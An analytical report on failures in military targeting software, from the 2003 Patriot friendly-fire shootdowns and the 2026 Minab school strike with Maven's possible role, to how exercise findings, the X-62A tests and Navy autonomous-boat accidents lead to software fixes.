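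On 22 March, a Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF inquiry. As the Tornado began its descent, the Patriot system classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, which asks an aircraft to identify itself, and got no reply. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and fired in self-defence.

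The second shootdown, on 2 April, killed Lieutenant Nathan White, the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. By Hawley's account, commanders had reacted to the loss of the Tornado by keeping launchers on standby, so that someone could check again before a battery fired. Radar interference then produced a false track that the system classified as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. He meant only to prepare them to fire, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The missile searched for a target with its own seeker, found no ballistic missile, and hit the F/A-18.

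| Area | Tornado, 22 March | F/A-18, 2 April |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | The RAF board found the software's criteria too broad | Interference created a false missile track |
| Identification equipment | The aircraft's IFF had a fault, and the battery lacked one set of codes | The Defense Science Board criticised IFF across the whole campaign |
| Training | Crews learned to react fast and trust the system, not to spot false alarms | Hawley found that the crew did what the Army had trained them to do |
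| Crew | Investigators found that they followed the rules | An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director |

The RAF board listed eight contributory factors in the loss of the Tornado. Engineers had based the classification criteria on anti-radiation missiles from around the world rather than on the known threat from Iraq. The Tornado's IFF probably had a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit, and the procedures for flying without IFF depended on the crew knowing that it had failed. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace. The board also faulted the rules of engagement, the planned flight routes and the instructions to aircrew.

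US Central Command traced the misidentification to the aircraft's transponder and found no negligence by the Patriot crew, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British minister told Parliament that "no single cause was to blame", according to Hansard (2004). These accounts are compatible. A reply from the IFF would have prevented the classification, so the transponder passes the counterfactual test. But the board also thought the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft if the crew had waited, because its flight path was changing. As in the tractor case, more than one repair could have removed most of the risk, and an inquiry that named only the transponder would have left the software's criteria unchanged.

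The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot friendly-fire incidents and warned that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes. It still identified three shortfalls, relying on reasoned judgement rather than a full reconstruction of events. The encrypted form of IFF (identification friend or foe) had performed very poorly, a problem already seen in exercises before the war. Air-defence systems shared too little information. Patriot's largely automatic way of operating, with crews trained to trust the software, was much better suited to heavy missile attacks than to airspace crowded with friendly aircraft.

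Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties while Patriot batteries engaged nine enemy missiles. If the software had wrongly classified one sortie in 10,000 as a missile, it would have produced about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, and nearly a third of the missiles shown on crews' screens would have been friendly aircraft. Crews could not have inferred this from a very low error rate per flight, and their training gave them little practice in doubting the screen. The Army acknowledged in a briefing that 12 years of focusing on ballistic missiles had weakened some of the skills for tracking other aircraft (*Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*, Government Executive, 2003).

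The reprimand shows how much judgements of a person can differ. The Army board thought the tactical director had enough evidence to stop the missile after launch. Hawley calls this hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable than it was, and doubts that the crew knew they had engaged an aircraft. In December 2004 a Central Command spokeswoman said no disciplinary action was warranted, according to a Washington Post report in the AI Incident Database. Hawley is not a neutral witness, since he had warned the Army about automatic mode in 1992 and the shootdowns proved him right. But the Defense Science Board also criticised the training and the automatic operation, which makes it hard to treat the tactical director's order as the main cause.

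The standby order deserves at least as much attention as the reprimand. It was a quick remedy for the first shootdown, and it meant that an ordinary instruction to make launchers ready had the effect of an order to fire. Nobody seems to have tested how the standby order would work with batteries in automatic mode. After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. That prevented a third mistake, but it could have left too little time to stop a real ballistic missile if any more had come.

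The RAF's commander asked for a cockpit warning for every kind of identification friend or foe (IFF) failure and an IFF check with controllers after every take-off. The US Army increased oversight of firing decisions and taught crews to question the system's classifications. Hawley wrote in 2017 that the Army had still not substantially lengthened the crews' training.

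## What investigators traced after the 2026 Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. Most public information about the cause comes from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously. They agree that the target data was old but differ on how much AI contributed.

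### The strike and the death toll

The strike happened on a Saturday, a school day in Iran. The Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) reports that teachers heard bombs were falling on Tehran, decided to send the children home and telephoned their parents. Some children were still waiting when missiles hit at least five buildings in a compound that held both the school and a base of the Revolutionary Guard, the military force that answers to Iran's supreme leader. AP could not establish how many missiles hit the school itself. Airwars (2026) counts at least two on the school and the pharmacy next to it.

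Iran kept most foreign journalists out and shut down the internet, so early figures came from a few people at the scene and from the state.

| Who counted | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Hospital doctors that evening, as a resident relayed it | At least 108, probably an undercount |
| Iranian state media the next day | About 150 |
| Iranian state media later | 168 |
| Iranian officials by mid-March | At least 175 |
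| Airwars, after months of work on open sources | 157 named people, 123 of them children; possibly up to 168 |

The figure of 168 is ambiguous. Associated Press gives it as state media's total, while Cohen, reporting for CNN, gives it as the number of children and adds 14 adults, which would make 182. Airwars' count is the most reliable because it is based on identified individuals. All the children on its list were 13 or younger, and most of the adults worked at the school. A UN fact-finding mission also reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). O'Connor's Newsweek article, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), gives 156, including 120 children.

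The physical evidence suggests that a working missile hit the building it was aimed at. Human Rights Watch (2026) concluded within about a week that accurate guided munitions had struck the site. *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* (2026), a New York Times report reprinted by Oman Observer, describes a video verified by the Times that shows a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the base beside the school, and states that only the United States uses Tomahawks in this war. Investigators therefore had to explain how a school became a target.

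### What officials have said publicly

As of late September, the US military had not formally accepted responsibility. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, came closest to an admission when he testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. In May he also told Congress that the investigation was "complex" because the school stood on an active Iranian cruise missile base (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*).

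President Trump blamed Iran in early March, then said he would accept the inquiry's findings. On 24 June he said, "I don't think it was us." In July he conceded that old intelligence or an American mistake might have been responsible, but he doubted that any report could be conclusive. He also suggested, without evidence, that pictures of American missile fragments at the site could be AI-generated.

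The anonymous accounts contradict him. By 12 March, people briefed on the preliminary findings had told the Times that the United States was responsible. Cohen's sources say the first two phases of battle damage assessment also indicated US responsibility within a week of the strike.

### How a school stayed on the target list

The school building was once part of the naval base, but a fence separated the two by 2016. Satellite images showed that by about 2017 the watchtowers were gone and the building had its own public entrances and a sports field painted on the asphalt. The walls were later painted blue and pink. Anyone could also have found the school online, since it had a website and appeared in Iranian business listings.

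At least one American analyst noticed the change and recorded it in 2019 in a digital intelligence tool, but that tool had no link to the official database from which the military develops targets, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation. A US official similarly told the Associated Press that one analyst had identified the school about seven years before the strike, but that the people who developed targets never learned of it.

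The official database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in updates. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to MIDB, so the people choosing targets could miss a correct observation in either one.

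The Defense Intelligence Agency, which runs MIDB, passed the site to Central Command with a code that marked the school building as military. Officers at Central Command used the agency's data to create the coordinates for the strike. When such data is old, intelligence officers are supposed to check it against newer material from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which handles satellite imagery. In March, investigators did not yet know why nobody had done so, or whether the Defense Intelligence Agency had newer information that it did not send.

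According to The Decoder, reviewers examined the building several times without updating the database, and the imagery was seven years old. If so, the age of the imagery doesn't fully explain the mistake, because imagery from 2019 should already have shown the sports field and the separate entrances. The reviewers may have missed these details, or seen them and trusted the database label.

A no-strike list, which records protected sites such as schools and hospitals, should have been a separate safeguard. Wes Bryant, who led civilian-harm assessments at the Pentagon's civilian protection centre, told Associated Press that people there knew the list was out of date. Work on updating it stopped when the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, cut the centre's staff. Bryant is one of the few insiders to speak under his own name. He was describing the list in general, not the entry for Minab.

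The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays CNN's account that the Pentagon's target-development platform also repeatedly alerted users to re-verify old intelligence. CNN's three sources said that senior commanders bypassed the warnings. Two of them attributed this to "expediency" in the rush to supply targets for the start of the war.

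Commanders could also have asked for target vetting, an optional review of whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable to skip vetting on the first day of a new campaign, but it is unclear whether commanders at Central Command asked for it.

US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds on average. But the Guard compound was almost certainly a deliberate target, selected in advance, so analysts had much longer than that to check it. If a fresh look at a site takes an analyst two hours, 50 analysts could check 1,000 sites in five eight-hour days. The real list was longer, and analysts could not update everything before the war began. Still, a few weeks of preparation might have been enough to check the first day's targets if commanders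 had made it a priority.

### How the blame moved towards AI

AI came under suspicion almost immediately. Reports had already linked Anthropic's language model, Claude, to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and the company was in a public dispute with the Pentagon. Investigators examined whether AI models or other data-processing software had caused the mistake. Officials told the Times in March that the cause was probably human error and unlikely to be new technology.

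On 18 March the news site Semafor published *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), which relied on former military officials and people familiar with parts of the bombing campaign. They said the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets. A fixed compound would probably have come from a list that Central Command had built up over decades. Albergotti argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because it can search far more material than people can, and even a simple internet search might have revealed the school.

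This was good evidence of how the site could have become a target without AI, but weaker evidence that AI played no part, because much of it described normal practice rather than the file on this strike. The argument that software could have caught the mistake also doesn't show what the software in use did. Reviewers who noticed an anomaly would normally have sent the site for computer-vision analysis, which compares images for changes, but nobody could tell Albergotti whether that had happened.

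Bloomberg's September account drew on officials familiar with the unpublished inquiry. According to Chennamkulath's *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (2026), these officials described a chain of failures: outdated intelligence, a wrong classification of the site, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. International Business Times UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) also lists cuts to civilian-harm staff as a cause and identifies the AI system as Palantir's Maven Smart System. Its headline overstates the case, because the Pentagon has not publicly blamed anyone and the officials listed AI as one of several contributors.

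The March and September accounts conflict less than their headlines do. People could have been at fault for the old record, as Albergotti's sources said, and staff could also have relied too much on software that used it. The accounts conflict more seriously over where the target came from. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the school site, whereas Albergotti's sources thought it was probably already on Central Command's list. Both could be right if Maven took the site from that list and ranked it highly. In October David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said he believed that a human had made the final decision. That is probably true, but a person can do so without checking the recommendation.

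Claude's role is even less certain. Officials told the Times that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Albergotti describes it as scanning and summarising documents. The Decoder, citing earlier reports, says Claude, running inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. That would be a much larger role, although "suggesting" could mean anything from finding a site to sorting an existing list. None of these accounts shows that Claude processed anything about the school.

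Palantir reportedly replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data. The Defense Intelligence Agency runs the database, so this is a fair answer about who should have corrected the record. But it doesn't address whether Maven showed users how old the record was, or whether the system made an unverified site look ready to strike. Palantir shares responsibility for those design questions with the Pentagon office that manages Maven.

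### What happened to the inquiry

The Pentagon announced an independent investigation in March and assigned it to a general from outside Central Command, whom it has not named. Three officials told Reuters that people inside the department call it a "15-6", the Army's term for a command investigation. Witnesses therefore do not get the confidentiality they would have in a safety inquiry.

Investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike. Cohen's sources say Central Command then "locked down" what the investigators had learned and allowed only a handful of officers to see it. Those interviews could have helped commanders who were still choosing targets. One source told CNN that officials knew within days how the mistake had happened, and by the end of the first month US and Israeli forces had struck about 13,000 targets. If other records were equally old, the same mistake could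 have happened again while few officers had access to the explanation.

The Times documented damage to 22 schools and 17 healthcare institutions in Iran, including the Minab school. Cooper has denied that there were similar cases, and Airwars (2026) quotes him as saying that a "comprehensive assessment" found no link to American munitions in the other 38. Outsiders can't check this without seeing the assessment.

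By early July, commanders had still not ordered the third phase of battle damage assessment. Cohen's sources called that unprecedented for such a prominent strike. The US official who defended the decision on grounds of independence also said the inquiry and the third phase could not run at the same time. One of Cohen's sources disagreed, saying they could have and that the assessment could have served as evidence.

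The official's concern about independence is reasonable, since the Defense Intelligence Agency would have been reviewing a strike based on its own data. But the investigating general submitted a report to Central Command in April, and the command has held it since. An inquiry is less independent when the command under investigation reviews the findings before anyone else can see them. The official attributed the delay to failures that went back years and needed further examination.

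Cohen's sources suspect a political motive for the failure to give the order. In 2025 a third-phase assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency contradicted Trump's statement that American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities, and the agency's director later lost his job. The sources say senior leaders did not want a repeat. The earlier episode makes this plausible, but the sources are anonymous and their account can't prove the motive.

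On 13 July, more than two dozen Democratic senators asked for an unclassified version of the findings and a plan to prevent another such strike. The Pentagon answered that the investigation was ongoing. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) cites an October Bloomberg report that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold the investigation report until after the 3 November elections, although it had been nearly finished for months. On 26 November, O'Connor wrote that the Pentagon had still not released its findings. After the 2021 Kabul strike, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and gave details in less than a month.

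### The changes to Maven

The military changed its software without publishing the report. Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg article. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Central Command also uses more publicly available information about civilian activity and has tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

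These remedies address the right problem. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 planned targets are now civilian sites, and that the new check flags nine of them along with 5 per cent of the other 990. Analysts would have about 59 flags to investigate, roughly 50 of them false. At two hours each, that would take 118 hours, compared with 2,000 hours to investigate every target. The check would still miss the tenth site, which might receive less scrutiny than before because the software had not flagged it.

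Maven still can't correct MIDB, the official database. If an analyst confirms that a flagged building is a school, someone also has to change the record in MIDB, or other systems that read it will receive the old label. The 2019 note failed at this step, and a flag inside Maven could too.

According to CNN, users already had warnings and commanders bypassed them. Another flag won't help if commanders can dismiss it just as easily when they are in a hurry. A stronger remedy would block a target from going forward until a named officer had either updated the intelligence or recorded a reason for not doing so. The available accounts describe stronger procedures but don't specify whether they include such a block.

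Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon and State Department adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk comes from failing to check the answer afterwards, not from whether a human or a machine made the decision. He also said that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so developers don't build them. The changes to Maven suggest that this has begun to improve. But nobody has published a test of the new checks, such as giving the system the pre-war records for Minab to see whether it flags the school. Minab can't be counted as a lesson learned until someone shows that the remedy works.

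### Sorting the causes

Most of the reported findings concern data or human causes. For each finding, the table also lists a record that would help confirm it.

| Finding | Kind of cause | Evidence so far | Record that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| The database still listed a military building | Data | Several sets of unnamed officials, who agree | The entry's full edit history |
| The 2019 note never reached the database | Data | Unnamed officials | The note, and a log of who opened or forwarded it |
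| The no-strike list was out of date | Data | Wes Bryant, by name | The list as it stood on 27 February |
| Commanders bypassed warnings | Human | Cohen's three sources | The alert as displayed, who dismissed it and why |
| Nobody refreshed the intelligence in time | Human | Unnamed officials; reason unknown | Requests for new imagery or vetting, and the replies |
| Staff relied too heavily on Maven | Human | Bloomberg's officials, at second hand | Approval times, and which source material staff opened |
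| Maven recommended the site | Data or model | Bloomberg, at second hand | Maven's inputs, version and output for this target |

The first two data causes also have human causes. Somebody decided not to connect the analyst's tool to the target database, and others let the replacement for MIDB fall years behind schedule.

Only the last row could describe an error by a model. That would be the case if Maven had current images or the school's website among its inputs and still classified the building as military, or if a language model left the age of the intelligence out of a summary. None of the published accounts describes either failure, so it is too early to call the strike an AI error or to rule that out.

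The counterfactual test gives a similar result. A correct record would have prevented the strike, since military experts told Albergotti that a site identified as a school would have been removed from the list. Acting on the warnings would probably have prevented it too, because a fresh check had a good chance of finding the school. Removing Maven might have changed nothing if the compound was already on the list. But without Maven, planners might have prepared fewer targets and spent longer on each, so the software's speed could have contributed to the strike even if its recommendation made no difference.

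Rerunning the February version of Maven on the same inputs could test part of this, if Central Command kept both. The human part would be harder to test because most officers probably know about Minab by now, but replacing the school with another converted building would solve that problem.

Records from the other targets may matter most for judging the commanders. The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime because US forces had acted recklessly. If the platform had shown the same warning about old intelligence on 600 of the first 1,000 targets, commanders would still have been wrong to ignore it, but it would have given them little help in deciding which sites to check first. If it had appeared on only 12, they could have had all 12 checked in a day, and bypassing the warning would look much more like recklessness.

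## How exercise and trial findings change software

An exercise finding changes software only after someone turns it into work that engineers can do and a budget can cover. For example, the finding that the detector mistook burnt-out tanks for working ones could take any of five forms after the review, and the form largely determines who chooses the remedy and who pays for it.

| What the finding becomes | Example | Who usually decides | Who usually pays |
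|---|---|---|---|
| Defect report | The detector misses more tanks than its contract allows | Programme office | The supplier, if the contract binds it to a figure |
| New requirement | Tell wrecks from working tanks | Programme office and the users' representatives | Programme office |
| Order to collect data | Film wrecks at night and in snow | Programme office and the units that fly the drones | Units give flying hours; the programme office pays for labelling |
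| Change to the display | Put the thermal picture beside each detection | Programme office, after trials with users | Programme office |
| Limit on use | Fire on a stationary tank only after a second check | Commander | The unit, in staff time |

Disputes over whether a finding is a defect or a new requirement are often about who pays for the change. If the contract required the detector to find 90 per cent of tanks but did not cover wrecks, the supplier can correctly reply that it works as specified and ask for more money to change it. The programme office may then have to wait for next year's budget, and until then the only remedy is to limit the detector's use.

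Some findings should not go to programmers. Air Force Times describes an experimental Air Force targeting model that in 2021 was right about 25 per cent of the time in real conditions, although its confidence score was 90 per cent. Major General Daniel Simpson blamed "the wrong training data", which changing the code would not have corrected.

### The queue for a fix

Under US rules, most findings go into a backlog, a ranked list of work still to do. Under the Department of Defense's *Operation of the Software Acquisition Pathway* (2020), which covers a purchasing route for custom software, programmes should enter faults in the backlog whether they appear in development or in operations. The programme manager and the organisation that wants the software draw up a user agreement that sets out who ranks the work, who accepts the result and who judges whether a release is ready for operations.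 The agreement also commits units to lend people for testing and feedback.

Programmes must deliver new capabilities at least once a year, and the rules encourage them to deliver more often. A fix that engineers finish a week after an annual release could wait 51 weeks to reach users. With a release every 90 days, it would wait about 12 weeks.

A finding can also go unfixed in a backlog, because a low-ranked item can stay there for years while newer ones are ranked above it. The Pentagon, now also called the Department of War, tightened its rules in September. Its *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026) requires software teams to document the findings of developmental tests, rank them in the backlog and track them until they are fixed. Each AI capability also needs measurable benchmarks, which its owners must check before deployment and keep monitoring in use.

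The tracking rule has gaps. Its stated purpose is "security improvement and validation", so a programme could read it as covering only security flaws. A brigade's complaint after an exercise may not count as a test finding. The instruction also excludes software built with research or prototype money until it moves into acquisition or operational use, which probably leaves out many systems in early trials.

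How the military buys software also affects whether users' feedback changes it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that the services' policies for the software route fully included repeated cycles of design and feedback, but their policies for urgent needs and major weapons did not. Air Force and Navy policies on urgent purchases, for example, did not explain how to apply users' feedback. A service that urgently buys a detector for a war could therefore get it to troops quickly but have no plan for handling their complaints.

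### Maven and the Scarlet Dragon exercises

*How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reviews a history of Maven by the journalist Katrina Manson. The project's first users, special operators in Somalia, received its first algorithms in 2017, found them useless and disconnected them. With a contractor's help, they later got some value from them. During one raid, an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom the human screeners had missed. Even so, more than half of the detections were wrong.

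Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, gives a different explanation. According to Pirate Wires, he told a Palantir conference that the models could detect cars and people, but staff working with whiteboards, PowerPoint and paper couldn't use the detections. If he is right, the project needed a better way of working rather than a better detector. Stanley's office oversees Maven and he was speaking at the supplier's event, so he had some reason to play down weak models. The models and the working methods were probably both at fault, and the project went on to work on both.

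Much of that work happened in Scarlet Dragon, an exercise series run by the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. It began in 2020 as a tabletop exercise and now takes place three times a year, according to the Department of War. Troops practise finding, approving and firing on targets, starting with simulations and ending with live rounds.

*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how the corps matched its exercises to a 90-day cycle of development, testing, feedback and release. Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, the corps's AI fires officer, set goals for the developers instead of fixed requirements, so a finding from one exercise could become a goal for the next. The contractor ECS Federal brought in suppliers and dropped them as needed, and managers sometimes gave two suppliers the same task to see whose approach worked better. MORSE Corporation ran continuous tests. Suppliers' engineers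 sat beside the troops, taught them the system and noted which features annoyed them.

In one case, soldiers noticed that an algorithm was performing worse as the weather changed, a typical example of distribution shift. They went to the developers, who quickly improved its performance across different weather conditions. At other times, operators switched off an algorithm when they saw its accuracy fall, a limit on use that doesn't require an engineer.

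The evidence for the weather fix is thin because it comes from soldiers' recollections and includes no accuracy figures from before or after the fix. Probasco left out details of the system because it is in operational use. The next exercise could have retested the fix only if the weather was bad again.

The corps moved this quickly partly because of unusual funding. Seventy per cent of the money came through an Army Research Laboratory announcement that invited a broad range of proposals. Some companies started before they had a final contract, and some worked at a loss, which few start-ups can afford for long. In 2022 the Pentagon's inspector general praised the team's contract management but urged it to document its processes more thoroughly. If soldiers' quick access to developers depends on a colonel who understands artillery, AI and contract law, they may lose it when he leaves.

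Senior commanders judged the project by how efficiently the corps could target, not by software milestones. On that measure, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a 2003 Iraq war targeting cell with more than 2,000 staff. The comparison is between an exercise and a war, and it shows how much work the software saved but not how many targets were correct.

Responsibility for fixes has also moved. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from 2022 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency produced the computer-vision models, while the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office paid for the Maven Smart System's licences. Complaints about a false detection and about the screen that displayed it could therefore go to different agencies. A memo in March 2026 put the AI office in charge of the whole system. The Pentagon's 2027 budget request includes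 $2.3 billion for the system and a related battle-management platform. Steady funding should help with faults that take longer than 90 days to fix, though a programme of record can also bring the fixed requirements that Scarlet Dragon avoided.

### How accurate Maven is

The best-known accuracy figures come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. Air Force Times repeated them in March 2026, reporting that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility, which fits what the soldiers noticed.

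O'Callaghan cited a different test to Air & Space Forces Magazine. AI alone had a precision of 44 per cent, meaning that it correctly identified 44 of every 100 objects it marked. People alone reached about 85 per cent. When the AI showed people where to look, they exceeded 95 per cent, and a job that had taken more than 320 minutes took about an hour.

A weak detector can help a good analyst. Suppose it marks 100 objects as vehicles and is right about 44. If the analyst keeps 42 of those and rejects 54 of the 56 false ones, 42 of the 44 objects passed on are vehicles, a precision of 95 per cent. But precision doesn't count the vehicles the detector missed. If it left another 30 unmarked, an analyst who checked only the marked objects would miss all 30, and precision would still be 95 per cent.

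The 2024 figures are too old to describe Maven now, since two years is long enough for eight 90-day cycles. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* lists among the programme's achievements models that "meet or exceed human detection", and CSIS writes that by all accounts Maven's performance has improved dramatically since the 2023–24 exercises. No newer percentage appears to be public. NGA is describing its own work, and CSIS is describing the whole system, which could become much faster without its detectors becoming more accurate. The detectors have very probably improved, but outsiders can't tell how much better they are in bad weather, where they were weakest.

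### The X-62A test aircraft

Engineers have revised software much faster on the X-62A, an F-16 that the US Air Force modified to imitate other aircraft and be flown by AI. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, had AI fly it in dogfights against a human pilot. The team went from installing the first AI agents to flying those dogfights in less than a year, according to Edwards Air Force Base, and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 test flights.

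That averages nearly 5,000 lines per flight, but a line count doesn't show how many changes fixed faults the flights exposed. Some may have added features or tidied the code.

In the cycle the Air Force Research Laboratory describes, engineers train an agent in simulation, then fly it to find out how the real aircraft differs from the simulated one. They update the agent from the flight data and can fly the new version within hours. If the aircraft turns more slowly than the simulator predicted, the difference is the finding, and the flight recording documents it. Engineers can then test the updated agent on the same turn that afternoon, repeating the event more exactly than most military systems can.

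An official on the project credits the aircraft's safety trip system for this pace. If the aircraft goes beyond set limits, the system disengages the AI and the pilots on board take over. A bad update is therefore much more likely to end a test than to cause a crash, so the team can try a new agent without first proving that it will never make a mistake. An independent check on every target could give the developers of a targeting system the same freedom, but an officer who approves a target in 11 seconds without opening the picture does not provide that check.

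The X-62A is also a single aircraft with expert crews. A service updating 500 drones at dozens of bases would have to install the new version on each one and tell the operators what had changed.

Researchers are now using the X-62A to test AI on harder problems. In February 2026 Lockheed Martin reported that its missile-evasion AI had moved from simulation to flight on the aircraft. The Air Force is also adding sensors so that researchers can test how AI combines data from different sensors, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed with live sensors*. Perception faults probably can't be fixed within hours, because engineers may have to collect and label new sensor data before retraining the AI.

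### The Navy's autonomous boats

On 23 June 2025 a support boat was towing an uncrewed vessel out of Channel Islands Harbor in California when the vessel's engine started. The vessel accelerated past the support boat and capsized it, throwing its captain into the water. Rescuers recovered the captain, who declined medical attention. In a statement published in DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*, the Navy command involved said its preliminary investigation indicated that the vessel had received an "inadvertent command" to start the engine. The Navy did not answer when asked whether the command came from a person or a technical fault. The team held a safety stand-down and began adding procedures.

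In July, an autonomous boat stalled during another test off California. While officials tried to fix a software glitch, a second boat hit the stalled one, vaulted over its deck and landed back in the water. Reuters, which obtained videos of the crash, reported that the two boats came from rival builders, Saronic and BlackSea Technologies. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents involved software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software.

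The accidents are well established, one by the Navy's statement and the other by video. Their causes are much less certain, because the explanation comes from one anonymous source and the Navy and both builders declined to comment. If external software sends commands to a boat that another company built, investigators need a log from each side, because with only one, each company could plausibly blame the other. If the boat's log shows an order to start the engine but the external software's log shows that it never sent one, the fault probably lies in the boat, in the link or with someone at another control.

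The known remedies are the new safety procedures and a paused contract. The Defense Innovation Unit, which had bought technology for the tests, indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, whose autonomy software controlled some of the vessels, according to two people familiar with the matter who spoke to Reuters. The Pentagon did not say why, and L3Harris said it stands behind its product. The pause would not have fixed the problem if the fault lay outside L3Harris's software. If the software was at fault, the pause may have kept a dangerous program off the water, but it also removed funding from the engineers best placed to repair it.

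The Navy office that bought the boats was too weak to push a remedy through. It had recently lost its admiral, and by August it was under review and might be closed.

The Navy has kept using boats of this kind. *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise* (Barrett, 2026) reports on an exercise with BlackSea's Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft, the model in the July crash videos. That suggests growing confidence, but a live-fire exercise doesn't retest whether a towed boat can start its own engine. A retest would send a towed boat the same stray command and check that the engine stays off. The retest could suit the Navy's new centre for training sailors and testing autonomous technology, which *US Navy stands up hub to prepare unmanned systems for combat* (Ceder, 2026) describes.

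Larger vessels have had similar trouble, though it developed more slowly. GAO's *Robotic Autonomous Systems* (2026), the public version of a classified 2025 report, found that the Navy had finalized the requirements for its two largest uncrewed vessels early, which kept them from evolving as needs changed. Robotic systems also had to compete for money with traditional ships and aircraft carriers, and leadership changes interrupted reform. Navy leaders outlined a more flexible approach in 2021 but had not put it into practice by March 2025. Later that year, the Navy placed its robotic systems under one acquisition executive, which may help. These findings suggest why it could be hard to find someone with the responsibility and money to act on a lesson from a trial, though they don't explain the small-boat accidents.

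### What supplier control does to speed

| Case | Time to a software change | Who had to agree | Published evidence of a retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven in Scarlet Dragon | Within a cycle or so of 90 days | Corps officers, programme managers and suppliers | Repeated exercises, but no figures for the weather fix |
| X-62A | Hours | One joint test team | New agents flew again, but not fault by fault |
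| Navy boats | Unknown | Two builders, software suppliers and at least two government offices | None |

The cases differ in difficulty as well as organisation, so the table can't prove that software with fewer owners gets fixed faster. But it is evidence that private ownership doesn't always slow fixes. Private companies wrote much of Maven's software, and they changed it quickly while they had engineers beside the users and hoped for more work.

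Software faults are harder to correct when a supplier leaves. Google let its Maven contract lapse in 2019 after its employees protested. The project kept using Google's algorithms, which another company maintained. Kraus writes that Apple bought that company in early 2020 and ended the work. The Pentagon may still have had a list of the algorithms' faults, but it had lost the people who knew how to correct them.

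A contract dispute can have a similar effect. In 2026 Anthropic, whose model Claude had powered Maven's language functions, refused to drop contract limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months, and Anthropic went to court. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said he could not easily switch to other models because connecting one to classified systems takes a lot of work. Old lessons also have to be rechecked when the model changes. If reviewers had found that Claude tended to leave dates out of summaries, they would have to test the replacement for the same fault and look for new ones.

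Contracts can reduce this dependence. Under the 2020 rules, programmes are to negotiate, as far as practicable, for source code, build procedures, test results and datasets, and to plan for handing the software to another contractor. The 2026 instruction requires enough rights to maintain and modify the software. For a detector, source code would be of little use without the weights, the labelled training images and the scripts that trained the model. A new contractor with the weights but not the images could retrain the detector on pictures of wrecks, but would have few of the original examples to stop it from getting worse at everything else. Suppliers know what those images are worth and will charge for them or refuse, so it is cheapest to negotiate for them before signing, while the suppliers still have competitors.

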